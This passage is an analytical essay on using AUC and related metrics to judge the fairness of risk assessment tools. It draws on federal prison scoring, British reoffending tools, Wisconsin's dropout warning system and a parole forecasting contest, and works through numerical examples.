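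The reviews test each scale separately, but a prisoner's credits depend on both. In the 2019 cohort, 7.0% of men had a medium or high rating only on the general scale, and 4.5% had one only on the violence scale. It is therefore unclear how much the two errors offset each other for Black men.

### New cut-points and the plan to use reconvictions

In April 2022 the Attorney General raised the cutoff between low and medium risk on both general scales. The change was meant to let more people earn the extra credits and to reduce racial disparities in who could earn them, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023). The disparities shrank for every group except Hispanic women, for whom the ratio did not change. Connecticut Public (2022) reported that the Justice Department did not change its assessment of violent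 risk because it saw it as an essential check.

The new cut-points do not correct the differential prediction, as the department acknowledged, because everyone keeps the same score. Under the old cut-points, the false positive rate was 50% for Black men and 24% for white men in the 2017 cohort. Under the new ones, it was 41% and 19% in the 2019 cohort. False negative rates rose by 9 percentage points for both groups, and the gap in predictive value widened from 2 points to 6. Some of these changes may come from differences between the cohorts.

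The department is also considering counting convictions instead of arrests, as experts and advocacy groups urged when it consulted them in September 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, to build a record of reconvictions. The National Institute of Justice wrote in 2024 that switching to convictions might remove some of the differential prediction, but the institute did not know when the data would be ready. In January 2026, GAO reported that it was still too soon to tell whether the department could collect and use the data.

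GAO also named the August 2024 review as the most recent. The next was due to cover people released in the year to September 2020, some of whom had PATTERN scores while in prison and may have left early because of them. The pandemic affected both releases and arrests that year, which will make those results harder to interpret. The journal article *Revalidation of the first step act risk assessment* (Labrecque, Hester and Gwinn, 2025) tests the tool's predictive strength and racial neutrality, but it is not an independent check because Labrecque and Hester also carried out the official reviews. PATTERN remains in use under the Federal Bureau of Prisons policy *First Step Act Assessments, Programming, and Incentives*, issued in May 2026.

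## When groups' AUCs differ and the score is not at fault

On PATTERN's general scale, AUC was 0.799 for white men and 0.753 for Black men. The tool may work less well for Black men, but AUC also depends on how much people's risks differ within a group. A score can therefore have a lower AUC in one group than in another even if every number it gives is correct.

### Correct scores with unequal AUCs

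C and D are two invented groups of 100 people each. Everyone's score equals their true risk, and both groups have a base rate of 50%.

| Group | Score | People | Positives | Negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.9 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| C | 0.1 | 50 | 5 | 45 |
| D | 0.6 | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| D | 0.4 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Each group has 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one positive and one negative. In group C, the positive scores higher in 45 × 45 = 2,025 pairs and ties in 450. Each tie counts as half, so the AUC is (2,025 + 225) / 2,500 = 0.90. In group D, the positive scores higher in only 900 pairs and ties in 1,200, so the AUC is 0.60.

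Nobody could build a better score for group D. If two people have true risks *p* and *q*, the chance that the first is positive and the second negative is *p*(1 − *q*), and the chance of the reverse is *q*(1 − *p*). The first chance minus the second is *p* − *q*, so ranking the person with the higher risk first is always more likely to be right than wrong. Group D's AUC is low because its members' risks are so similar that this ranking is never much more likely to be right than wrong.

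Averaging over all pairs gives a formula for the AUC of any correct score:

AUC = ½ + *D* / (4π(1 − π)),

where π is the base rate and *D* is the average difference in risk between two people drawn at random. In group C, half of such draws match a 0.9 with a 0.1 and the other half match equals, so *D* is 0.4 and the AUC is 0.5 + 0.4. In group D, *D* is 0.1.

AUC also depends on the base rate. If half of a group had a risk of 0 and half had a risk of 0.2, *D* would again be 0.1, but the base rate would be 10%. The AUC would be 0.78, compared with 0.60 in the previous group, even though the gap between high-risk and low-risk people is 0.2 in both.

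### Evidence from England and Wales

Real populations also differ in this way. Howard (2017), in *The Effect of Sample Heterogeneity and Risk Categorization* (*Criminal Justice and Behavior*), took the real scores of 224,771 convicted offenders in England and Wales on two risk tools and paired them with synthetic data on reoffending. His results therefore depend on how the scores are distributed, not on whether they are right.

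Differences in sample make-up alone caused predictive validity to vary by 10 to 20% "over chance" between subpopulations. If that percentage refers to the AUC's distance above 0.5, a tool with an AUC of 0.75 in one group could have one of 0.775 to 0.80 in another without being any better. AUCs were higher for groups of women, whose scores varied more, and lower for samples restricted to certain offences or sentences.

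Howard also found that AUC falls when a tool sorts people into a few categories, especially categories of unequal size. Suppose 100 people have risks of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, with 20 people at each level. By the formula above, a score that distinguishes all five levels has an AUC of 0.82. If the tool instead labels the 40 people with the lowest risks "low" and the other 60 "high", the AUC is 0.74. If it labels only the top 20 "high", the AUC is 0.66. In the PATTERN data, ranking men by the four risk levels instead of the full score lowered the AUC by about 0.03 for white men and 0.02 for Black men.

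These results undermine one argument for AUC, that its fixed chance level makes results from different places easy to compare. A useless tool scores 0.5 everywhere, but the best attainable score varies, as groups C and D show. AUCs from different data sets are comparable only if risk is about equally spread in both and the tools use similar categories. Comparing two tools on the same people removes any difference in the spread of risk. The claim that PATTERN was "15% more predictive" than other tools compared AUCs from one population with AUCs from others, so such differences could have affected it.

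The technical appendix to the Ministry of Justice's *Revalidation* (2024), a check of the British government's own tools, gives the same warning, using age as an example. Since age predicts most kinds of reoffending, a tool that uses age will usually rank people less well within one age band than across all ages.

The main volume has a good example. Craik, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Revalidation*, followed 81,258 people who began supervision in the community in late 2018. The tool for general reoffending, OGRS3, had a concordance of 0.736 for everyone and 0.711 for the 44,684 who had received a full assessment, a group with a higher reoffending rate (56% against 45%). Yet its average prediction was more accurate for the assessed group (1.1 percentage points too high) than for everyone (3.8 points too high). Howard is one of the report's authors, so the report is not independent of his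 earlier article.

Among the people with full assessments, the general tools ranked women by risk more accurately than men, and ranked Black people and people of mixed ethnicity less accurately than white and Asian people. For every ethnic group, the gap between predicted and actual reoffending was either not statistically significant or "negligible". This is consistent with risk being less spread out in some groups, but does not prove that it is. The report calls a gap negligible if the odds change by less than a quarter, so a prediction of 50% passes if the true rate is anywhere from about 44 to 56%. An error as large as PATTERN's overprediction for Black men, 6.6 points, would only just exceed that limit.

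### The argument from infra-marginality

In *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) make the best-known case against judging a score by group error rates. They think an agency should estimate each person's risk as well as it can and then apply one threshold to everybody, so that people with similar risks get similar treatment. Fairness under such a rule depends on whether the person at the margin, the least risky person whom a judge detains, is equally risky in every group. Error rates also count people far from the margin, so they depend on each group's distribution of risk as well as on the rule. Economists call this the problem of *infra-marginality*.

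With a threshold of 0.5, the false positive rate is 10% in group C and 40% in group D, although the scores are correct and the threshold is the same. To raise group C's rate to 40%, the agency would have to detain a third of the people in group C whose risk is 10%. To lower group D's rate to 10%, it would have to release three quarters of the people in group D whose risk is 60%, while detaining everyone in group C whose risk is 90%. Corbett-Davies and Goel warn that such adjustments can harm members of every group, including the one they are supposed to protect.

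They explicitly include AUC among the measures they criticise, although it does not quite fit their definition of the class as measures computed from a table of decisions and outcomes. AUC needs the whole ranking and involves no decisions. The first half of their argument still applies in full, since a correct score can have an AUC of 0.90 in one group and 0.60 in another. The second half applies differently, because changing a group's threshold does not change its AUC. Requiring equal AUCs therefore gives an agency no reason to use different thresholds, but it does give the agency a reason to discard information. In the example, the agency can make the two AUCs equal by giving three in every eight members of group C the wrong one of the group's two scores.

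In a 2023 revision under the same title, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues still list AUC with the error rates, and argue that people should judge an algorithm by its consequences. They distinguish cases like diabetes screening, where a clinic could test everyone and the same threshold suits every patient, from college admissions, where places are limited and people disagree about what to aim for. They also mention a 2019 Idaho bill, which did not pass, that would have required equal error rates from pretrial risk tools.

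The argument's weak point is the phrase "true risk", because a person's risk depends on what the agency knows about them. Suppose that group D is like group C, with half its members at 0.9 and half at 0.1, but the agency has poor records on group D and can only sort its members into two mixed classes. One class has five people at 0.9 for every three at 0.1, so 60% of its members are positives. The other has the reverse ratio, so 40% are positives. The agency's score for group D is then 0.6 or 0.4, it is calibrated, and its AUC is 0.60. The scores and outcomes are the same as before, but now a better score exists, with an AUC of 0.90.

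Corbett-Davies and Goel describe a deliberate version of this. A bank that wants to refuse loans to minority applicants could score people by neighbourhood only, ignoring income and credit history. If both groups default equally often within each neighbourhood, the score is calibrated, yet the bank turns away creditworthy people who live in neighbourhoods with high default rates. A calibration check would not reveal the problem, but a low AUC among minority applicants might. A gap in AUC is therefore a reason to ask whether the score's developer could find out more about the group with the lower AUC.

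### People, coins and rooms

The philosopher Brian Hedden makes a more general argument in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). To test whether a criterion is necessary for fairness, he looks for an indisputably fair prediction method and checks whether it can violate the criterion.

In his example, each person gets a coin at random, labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes at random into one of two rooms. The task is to predict whose coin will land heads. The method uses the labelled chance as the score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. It does not use the room, and no other method could do better.

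In the first room, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In the second room, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads as often as their labels indicate, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | First room | Second room |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
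| Positive predictive value | 75% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Hedden lists eleven statistical criteria of fairness, and the method violates all but calibration within groups. This goes further than the impossibility results, which concern groups with different base rates, because here the base rates are equal. Equality of AUCs is not on his list, but the last row, which follows from his numbers, shows that the method violates it too. If the method is fair, equal AUCs cannot be necessary for fairness.

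Hedden acknowledges that rooms are not the basis of historical oppression and do not affect which coin a person holds, whereas race and sex affect people's lives and the facts a tool uses. He also allows that breaking one of the ten criteria may be some evidence of unfairness, and he does not think calibration is enough for fairness.

The published reply is by Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi. According to Hertweck's summary in *People are not coins* (2023), they accept that the argument is valid but doubt that it matters for most real tools. One can learn a coin's chance of heads by tossing that coin a thousand times, but a tool that predicts reoffending has to rely on data about other people, because one person's history is never enough. Such predictions may be morally different, so the criteria that Hedden rejects could still be necessary for them.

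Hedden partly anticipated this reply. He also imagines a perfectly calibrated tool for predicting reoffending, whatever data it uses, and randomly assigns the people it scores to two rooms. The same criteria can fail, yet the tool is not unfair to anyone because of their room. The reply therefore doesn't seem to make equal AUCs a condition of fairness, but it matters in practice. A coin's label is correct by assumption, while a tool that learned mostly from one group's data may be wrong about another group, and a lower AUC is one way that could show up.

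The example of the random rooms also doesn't apply well to large groups. Chance can easily give two rooms of 20 people very different coins, but with thousands of people in each room, the spread of risk would be almost the same in both, and so would the AUCs. If the AUCs of two large groups differ clearly, somebody should look for a cause other than chance.

### Testing whether the spread explains a gap

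In *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) consider several ways groups can differ, such as in their characteristics, in how often the outcome occurs, or in how those characteristics relate to the outcome. The best possible model is not guaranteed to perform equally well across groups in any of these cases, even with unlimited and representative data.

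Their test reweights the whole population to resemble one group in some chosen respect, then compares the population's new AUC with the group's own. In the 200-person example, the AUC is 0.80 for everyone and 0.747 for group A. A quarter of group A's members have a score of 0.8. If we weight all 200 people so that those with a score of 0.8 also make up a quarter, the population's AUC becomes 0.747, so the distribution of scores explains the whole difference. It would not explain the whole difference with PATTERN, because men of different races with the same score reoffended at different rates.

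An analyst can also match groups on the score's inputs, such as age and income. If that removes the gap, the inputs probably have the same relation to the outcome in each group. Pfohl and colleagues tried this on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. People's characteristics explained much of the difference in performance when the model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted who had public health insurance. In the insurance task, adding a person's group to the inputs improved predictions for nearly every group.

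A bad model can pass these tests. If the facts have the same relation to the outcome in both groups, a model that ignores group membership makes the same errors about similar people in each, however large those errors are. Matching on the score, like a calibration check, would not catch the bank that scores people by neighbourhood. The researchers also assume that the recorded outcome is the right one to predict and that the data represent the people the tool will be used on.

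### When the recorded outcome is biased

That assumption often fails. Corbett-Davies and Goel call the problem *label bias*. Black and white Americans who commit the same offence are often arrested at different rates, especially for minor crimes such as drug use. The British tools predict only proven reoffending, so Craik and colleagues leave out any offence that nobody reported or that did not lead to a conviction or caution.

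Groups can have equal AUCs despite label bias. Suppose the two groups in the 200-person example actually behave alike. In each, 75 people have an 80% chance of reoffending and 25 a 20% chance, so 65 of 100 reoffend. In group B, the police arrest everyone who reoffends. In group A, 50 of the 75 high-risk people live in places where only one offender in four is arrested, so their chance of arrest is 20%. A tool trained on arrests gives those 50 people a score of 0.2.

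The result is identical to the original table, with equal AUCs and calibration within each group. But of the 75 people in group A with a low score, 45 reoffend and only 15 are arrested. When the outcome is reoffending instead of arrest, the AUC is 0.58 in group A and still 0.747 in group B. An agency using the score would treat three times as many people in group B as high risk for the same conduct, and nobody could detect this disparity by checking the score against arrests.

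Label bias can also produce an AUC gap where there should be none. Suppose half of each group has a 60% chance of reoffending and the other half has a 20% chance, and a tool correctly sorts everyone into these halves. If the police catch everyone who reoffends in one group but only a random half of those who do in the other, the AUC is 0.71 for the first group and 0.66 for the second, even though the tool predicts actual reoffending equally well in both.

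Corbett-Davies and Goel see no easy solution, because usually only arrests and convictions can be observed. They suggest predicting arrests for violence, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias. If police arrest Black men more readily for minor offences, PATTERN's general scale overstates their risk of reoffending by more than the official reviews found, because the reviews also relied on arrests.

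### The Allegheny child-welfare tool

All of these explanations apply to Allegheny County's tool for screening reports of child neglect. The tool's AUC for predicting removal from home was 0.74 for Black children and 0.77 for other children.

A difference in the spread of risk could explain the whole gap. With equal base rates and correct scores, the gap would arise if risk varied about a ninth less among Black children than among others. That is at the lower end of the variation Howard found between groups of offenders, if his percentages refer to the AUC's distance above 0.5. The gap could also mean that the county's records are less informative about the dangers facing Black children, in which case better data might close it. It could also be due to chance if the sample is small enough.

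As with PATTERN, only a comparison of outcomes at the same score could show whether the tool overstates or understates risk for Black children. Even that comparison would treat removals as a direct record of harm, when they are decisions by caseworkers and a court. If officials remove Black children in circumstances where they would leave other children at home, a tool that predicts removals accurately will give Black children higher scores for the same circumstances. Its AUC for Black children might be lower, equal or higher, depending on how predictable those decisions are, so an AUC gap of zero would not rule out this problem any more than a gap of 0.03 would.

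The tool can also influence the outcome it predicts, because officials are unlikely to remove a child from a family they never investigate. Pfohl and colleagues show that if inclusion in the data depends both on the outcome and on a person's group or characteristics, even the best model for the recorded cases may be miscalibrated for the population. Analysts cannot detect this miscalibration from the recorded cases alone. A stronger test would use an outcome that caseworkers do not decide, such as hospital treatment for injuries, and check whether it is equally common in each group among children with the same score.

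## Thresholds and the decisions actually made

AUC is calculated without a threshold, but most agencies that use risk scores need one. A federal prisoner rated low risk by PATTERN can earn credits faster than one rated medium risk, even if their scores differ by a single point. Once an agency chooses a threshold, its errors depend on one point of the ROC curve, while AUC depends on the whole curve. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues conclude that AUC, as agencies now use it, is not a valid measure of a risk tool's quality, but Baker and colleagues reply that AUC is not the problem.

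### A higher AUC with more mistakes

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues start with small invented rankings of five positives (P) and five negatives (N).

| Tool | Lowest to highest score | AUC | Correct if the top five count as high risk | Correct at the best cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | N N N P P N N P P P | 0.84 | 60% | 80% |
| Second | P N N N N P P P P N | 0.64 | 80% | 80% |
| Third | N N N P N P N P P P | 0.88 | 80% | 80% |
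| Fourth | N N N N P P P P N P | 0.84 | 80% | 90% |

The first two tools are the pair from the discussion of COMPAS, in which the tool with the higher AUC makes twice as many mistakes. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues note that moving the first tool's cut-off by one place would raise its accuracy to only 70%. But moving it by two places, in either direction, raises it to 80%, the same as the second tool. The pair therefore shows only that the first tool's cut-off was in a bad place.

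Their other pair of tools is more convincing. The third tool has a higher AUC than the fourth, but it classifies at most eight of its ten people correctly at any threshold. The fourth classifies nine correctly if the six people with the highest scores count as high risk. If an agency chose the third tool for its AUC and left the threshold for later, no threshold it then set could match the fourth tool's nine correct answers.

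The third tool is still better for some purposes. An agency that can help only three people would do better with it, because its top three are all positives, while the fourth tool's top three include a negative. The two ROC curves cross, so which tool is better depends on the cut-off.

### The costs behind a threshold

Every threshold also implies a view of how bad the two kinds of error are. If a group has *P* positives and *N* negatives, the total cost of the errors at a given threshold is

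*P* × *C*(FN) × (1 − TPR) + *N* × *C*(FP) × FPR,

where *C*(FN) is the cost of a false negative and *C*(FP) the cost of a false positive. (The formula in the paper swaps *P* and *N*, which gives wrong answers unless they are equal.) Lowering the threshold reduces the total cost as long as the next stretch of the ROC curve is steeper than

(*N* × *C*(FP)) / (*P* × *C*(FN)).

The curve for the 200-person example has two segments, with slopes of 4 and 0.25, and there are as many positives as negatives. Treating only the people with a score of 0.8 as high risk is therefore the best policy if a false positive is between a quarter as bad and four times as bad as a false negative. The agency should treat nobody as high risk if a false positive is worse than that range, and everybody if it is less bad.

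An agency that sets a cut-off takes a position on how much harm false positives do relative to false negatives, even if nobody writes it down. AUC discards the slopes of the ROC curve, which describe this trade-off at each cut-off, so it cannot show what position the agency has taken or what a different position would lead to. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues therefore accuse developers who choose and defend tools by AUC of hiding policy choices that belong to policymakers and the people affected. They point out that the Justice Department made such a policy choice when it moved PATTERN's cut-points, partly to reduce racial disparities.

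This seems to be their best argument, although it applies more to how agencies use AUC than to AUC itself. An agency can report an AUC and still explain its threshold. The choice of threshold is hidden only when the agency offers the AUC as proof that the tool works well in practice.

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues are less convincing when they work backwards from an AUC to an error rate. Their formula assumes that all ways of making a given number of errors are equally likely. They use it to estimate that PATTERN's violence scale, which had an AUC of about 0.78 and 15% positives, misclassifies about 7.5% of people in the average case. But in the 2019 cohort, 29% of white men and 47% of Black men with no new arrest for violence had a medium or high rating on that scale. If those ratings count as positive predictions, false positives alone far exceed 7.5%. The estimate illustrates their own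 warning that AUC does not measure how many errors a tool makes.

### How much of the reply holds

Both sides have a stake in this dispute. Three of the critics work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which has criticised PATTERN. Two of the defenders helped develop models that schools use widely to predict dropout.

Baker and colleagues rightly object that the critics judge AUC against accuracy, which is a worse measure, especially when the outcome is rare. They also note that reports for the public often use "accuracy" loosely to mean any kind of predictive success. One of the reports that the critics accuse of confusing AUC with accuracy has a footnote explaining that it measures accuracy by AUC.

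The argument about thresholds still holds despite this objection, because it doesn't depend on accuracy. If a false positive counts twice as much as a false negative, the lowest weighted error total in the ranking example is 2 for both the third and the fourth tool. If a false negative counts twice as much, the lowest total is 2 for the third tool and 1 for the fourth. AUC ranks the third tool higher in both cases.

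Baker and colleagues also argue that any single metric would have most of the faults the critics list. Accuracy does not measure calibration either, and neither AUC nor accuracy penalises a tool for working better in one group than in another. This is a fair reply to much of the critics' paper, but not to its central complaint, because an error rate at the agency's own cut-off describes what happens there and AUC does not.

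They write that accuracy has no closed-form confidence interval, so analysts have to use bootstrapping (drawing many new samples from the data) or something similar. This looks wrong, because accuracy at a fixed threshold is a proportion, and introductory textbooks give the standard error of a proportion as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). In the 200-person example, accuracy at a threshold of 0.8 is 80%, and the formula gives a 95% interval of about 74 to 86%. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives almost the same interval for the AUC, 0.74 to 0.86. The interval for accuracy is too optimistic if the analyst chose the threshold using the same 200 people, but that is a reason to test on new data.

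Baker and colleagues' best point is that agencies often choose thresholds later, or use several. A school may offer two kinds of help with different costs, and many tools only advise the person who makes the decision. A developer may also want to set a different threshold for each group after training to reduce a disparity, which requires a model that works well at a range of thresholds. Baker and colleagues also note that a developer who has to pick one model needs a single number to rank the candidates, which a ROC curve doesn't provide, but the expected cost at the planned threshold is also a single number.

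They overstate the critics' position by suggesting that the critics want to abolish AUC. Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues advise developers to choose the right metrics for the task, "which may or may not include AUC", and Baker and colleagues advise against relying on AUC alone. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether AUC should be the default. The critics have the better case when a tool's cut-off is already known.

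### Wisconsin's dropout warning system

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department ran a system that Knowles developed to predict which students would fail to graduate from high school on time. His *Of Needles and Haystacks* reports that nearly 225,000 students received a prediction at the start and end of each school year. Knowles used AUC to choose the model, but he also advised weighing the consequences of different errors.

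The system gave each student a probability of graduating on time and a label of low, moderate or high risk. It labelled a student high risk if that probability, plus a margin of about 3 percentage points, was below 78.5%, so the cut-off was a risk of about 24.5%. If the probabilities had been right, this cut-off would have implied that missing a future dropout was about three times as bad as a false alarm. But the department did not choose that ratio. It resulted from setting the 78.5% threshold to balance the number of students in each category.

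*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) examined the predictions for about 215,000 eighth-graders. The AUC was 0.80, below the 0.86 the developer had expected but still respectable. About 97% of students labeled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of those labeled moderate-risk and just under 70% of those labeled high-risk.

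Most students labeled high-risk graduated on time. Removing the label from every student would have increased the share of correct predictions, which supports Baker and colleagues' view of accuracy. Whether the false alarms mattered depends on how the label affected students.

Perdomo and colleagues compared White and non-White students who had the same actual graduation rate. Where 20% did not graduate on time, the system predicted a risk of about 65% for White students and about 40% for non-White students. A school that first helped the students with the highest predicted risk would have reached White students before non-White classmates who were equally at risk.

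An investigation by the news site The Markup, which Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues cite, found a much higher false positive rate among Black and Latino students than among White students. Any harm from false labels would therefore have fallen disproportionately on Black and Latino students. The investigation also found that the labels stigmatised students and that teachers had received little training.

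These findings are compatible because a group with a much higher base rate can have many more people above the cut-off, including many who will not have the predicted outcome, even if the tool understates that group's risk relative to another's. In the 2019–20 school year, only 75% of Black students graduated on time, compared with over 94% of White students. PATTERN's violence scale shows the same combination. The overall AUC of 0.80 does not reveal either problem.

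Perdomo and colleagues also tested whether the risk labels helped students graduate. They compared students just above a cut-off with students just below it, who had almost the same predicted risk but different labels. Changing a student's label from moderate to high risk was estimated to raise the chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 12). The estimate for changing it from low to moderate was 2 points (−3 to 7).

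Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues describe this as a finding that the system had no impact, but the study's result is less certain. The label may have had no effect or a large benefit, since 5 points is about the difference between a Wisconsin school at the 35th percentile for graduation and one at the 85th. A clearer answer would require records of what schools did for students. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) reports that the state did not collect these systematically and did not tell schools how to act on the scores.

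Perdomo and colleagues doubt that the state needed individual scores. Five schools accounted for 10% of the state's dropouts. The researchers argue that ranking students only by information about their schools and districts would have directed help just as effectively, even though adding information about individuals makes the predictions slightly more accurate. Their argument assumes that help works equally well for any student who is not already very likely to graduate. If they are right, further improving the model's AUC would have helped students little or not at all.

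Baker and colleagues respond that bias, ineffective help and untrained teachers are serious problems whichever metric a developer uses. They are right about the ineffective help, since no metric would have made it work. But an evaluation that compared outcomes at the same score, or error rates at the cut-off, would have found the racial differences. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (2023) told school districts in a letter that it was pausing the system from October 12, 2023, to explore tools that better met the needs of schools and students.

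### A fairness penalty that entrants could avoid

Using a threshold does not guarantee a sensible evaluation. In 2021 the National Institute of Justice held a contest to predict new arrests among people on parole in Georgia. It gave entrants data on about 18,000 people and asked them to estimate the chance of a new arrest for each of another 7,807. The contest had three rounds, one for each of the first three years on parole.

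The institute scored the predictions with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for an arrest and 0 for none). Lower is better. For a separate set of fairness prizes, it used

(1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR(Black) − FPR(white)|),

where higher is better. Anyone with a predicted probability of 0.5 or more counted as high risk. White, Applegarth and colleagues (2022), in *The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge*, explain that the institute chose false positive rates because a wrong high-risk label can lead to excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes.

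An entrant can avoid the formula's penalty by replacing every prediction of 0.5 or more with 0.4999. Every prediction is then below 0.5, so nobody counts as high risk and both false positive rates are zero.

Capping predictions at 0.4999 worsens the Brier score very little. If a person's true chance of arrest is 60%, a prediction of 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.24, and a prediction of 0.4999 has one of about 0.25. If a tenth of the people had a true chance of 60% and nobody had a higher one, capping their predictions would worsen the Brier score by only 0.001. A gap of one percentage point between the false positive rates would reduce the entrant's score by about eight times as much.

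The effect is much larger in the 200-person example if groups A and B take the place of the two races:

| Predictions | Brier score | Gap in false positive rates | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.16 | 35 points | 0.54 |
| Capped, 0.4999 and 0.2 | 0.205 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.4999 for everyone | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 |

The original predictions are calibrated within both groups, but they score worse than a tool that gives everyone the same prediction. The capped predictions score much better than both. Their AUC is still 0.80 because capping does not change the order of the two values, so AUC would not reveal the capping either.

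Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score in the NIJ recidivism forecasting challenge*, used the contest's training data to compare capping with more elaborate methods, such as penalising the gap between the groups' average scores during training. All the models had Brier scores of 0.192 or 0.193. Their fairness scores ranged from 0.787 to 0.808, and capping did at least as well as every other method. Mohler and Porter point out that capped predictions are useless in practice because they identify nobody who needs more support.

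They also entered the contest, capping their predictions for women, and came first, third and second in the three rounds of the women's fairness prize. Their predictions for men, which they did not cap, did not reach the top five in any round.

Gio Circo and Andrew Wheeler, who also won prizes, used the same method. Wheeler (2022) writes about fairness penalties in *New paper* that "you sometimes have to be careful what you wish for." Wheeler had objected in an earlier post, *Prelim results for NIJ Recidivism Challenge* (2021), that a threshold of 0.5 made no sense in practice.

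The official figures do not show how many others did this. Of the 15 winning entries for women's fairness, 11 had no penalty, compared with 4 of the 15 for men. But an entry could avoid a penalty without capping if its model's probabilities never reached 0.5. This was easier for women because fewer of them had a new arrest, about 21% in the first year compared with 31% of men. White and colleagues report that simple models that gave everyone the average rate for their sex, race or age also avoided the penalty, because none of those averages reached 0.5.

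The National Institute of Justice noticed that the contest's winners had smaller penalties than other entrants and suggested that fairness had improved along with accuracy. The contest is poor evidence for this, because a small penalty could mean either that a model treated the two races alike or that it classified almost nobody as high risk.

A better rule would have based the threshold on an actual decision. If parole officers have time to supervise a fifth of the people closely, the contest could have counted the fifth with the highest predictions as high risk and compared false positive rates between groups. Capping predictions would not have helped entrants then, because a fifth of the people would always count as high risk. Entrants could still have shifted one group's predictions to close the gap, but the Brier score would have penalised large shifts.

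### Partial AUC

An agency that knows roughly where its cut-off will fall can measure the area under only the relevant part of the ROC curve, called the *partial AUC*. Baker and colleagues recommend this for such cases, and give the example of a model that predicts who will fail a course. Its performance when it predicts failure for 5% of students may matter a great deal, while its performance when it predicts failure for 90% is probably irrelevant.

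The partial AUC is calculated like the full AUC, but only up to a chosen false positive rate. Dividing it by the width of that range gives the average true positive rate within the range, which is easier to read.

Two tools both have an AUC of 0.80 for the 200 people, but which one is better depends on the false positive rate. The original tool gives 80 positives and 20 negatives a score of 0.8. The alternative gives 60 positives a score of 1 and everyone else the same lower score. Between false positive rates of 0 and 0.2, the original tool's ROC curve rises from 0 to 0.8, so its average true positive rate is 0.40. The alternative's curve rises from 0.6 to 0.68, an average of 0.64, so it is better for an agency that can tolerate few false positives. From 0.2 to 1, the original tool is better, with an average of 0.90 compared with 0.84.

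Partial AUC can also show differences between groups that the full AUC does not. Between false positive rates of 0 and 0.1, the original tool's average true positive rate is 0.35 in group A and 0.11 in group B, although the full AUC is 0.747 in both.

It still uses only the order of the scores within each group, so halving every score or adding 2 to every score in one group leaves it unchanged. The agency also has to choose the range, and a developer who chooses it after seeing the results can pick one that makes a preferred model look better.

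### Net benefit

*Net benefit* takes the costs of errors into account directly. Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin proposed it in 2006 for medical prediction models. The user first chooses a threshold probability *t*, the risk at which treating a person becomes worthwhile. Then

net benefit = TP/*n* − FP/*n* × *t*/(1 − *t*),

where TP and FP are the numbers of true and false positives among *n* people. The fraction *t*/(1 − *t*) is the cost of a false positive relative to the benefit of a true positive. With *t* = 0.5 they count equally. A guideline that recommends a statin from a ten-year risk of 5% uses a weight of 0.05/0.95, or 1/19. It implies that treating up to 19 people who would have stayed well is acceptable in order to treat one who would have had a heart attack or stroke.

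Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. A score is useful at a given *t* only if it does better than both treating nobody and treating everybody. The next table compares these policies for the 200 people.

| Policy | AUC | *t* = 0.25 | *t* = 0.5 | *t* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Alternative score | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Original score, halved | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
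| Treat everybody | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0 | −1.00 |

At *t* = 0.5, for example, the original score produces 80 true positives and 20 false positives, so its net benefit is (80 − 20)/200 = 0.30. The halved score treats nobody at that threshold, so its net benefit is zero. All three scores have the same AUC, but their net benefits differ. Net benefit also uses the same weights for every tool, which meets Hand's objection to AUC. A decision curve plots net benefit over a range of thresholds, so people who disagree about the relative harms of errors can see whether their disagreement affects the choice of tool.

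Computing net benefit separately for each group can reveal a shift in one group's scores. In the eight-person example, the tool adds 2 to everyone's score in group B, and the agency uses a cut-off of 3. If false positives and false negatives count equally, the net benefit in group A is 0.5, the highest possible value. In group B it is 0, because the agency treats everybody.

Comparing raw net benefit between groups can mislead when base rates differ, because net benefit can never exceed the base rate. In the 200-person example with *t* = 0.5, net benefit is 0.15 in group A and 0.45 in group B. Without a score, the best policy would be to treat nobody in group A, for a net benefit of 0, and everybody in group B, for a net benefit of 0.30. The score therefore adds 0.15 in each group. But its false positive rate is 8% in group A and 43% in group B, so the equal gain does not resolve ProPublica's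 complaint about COMPAS.

Using net benefit also means assuming that treating a positive does some good. Nobody knows whether it did in Wisconsin. A decision curve for the state's dropout system would have counted every future dropout labeled high-risk as a success, even if the school did nothing for that student.

In 2025 Ben Van Calster and colleagues published guidance on measuring the performance of AI models that support medical decisions. They reviewed 32 measures and recommended reporting the AUC, which measures ranking, along with three items that assess other aspects of performance: a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the scores of people with and without the outcome.

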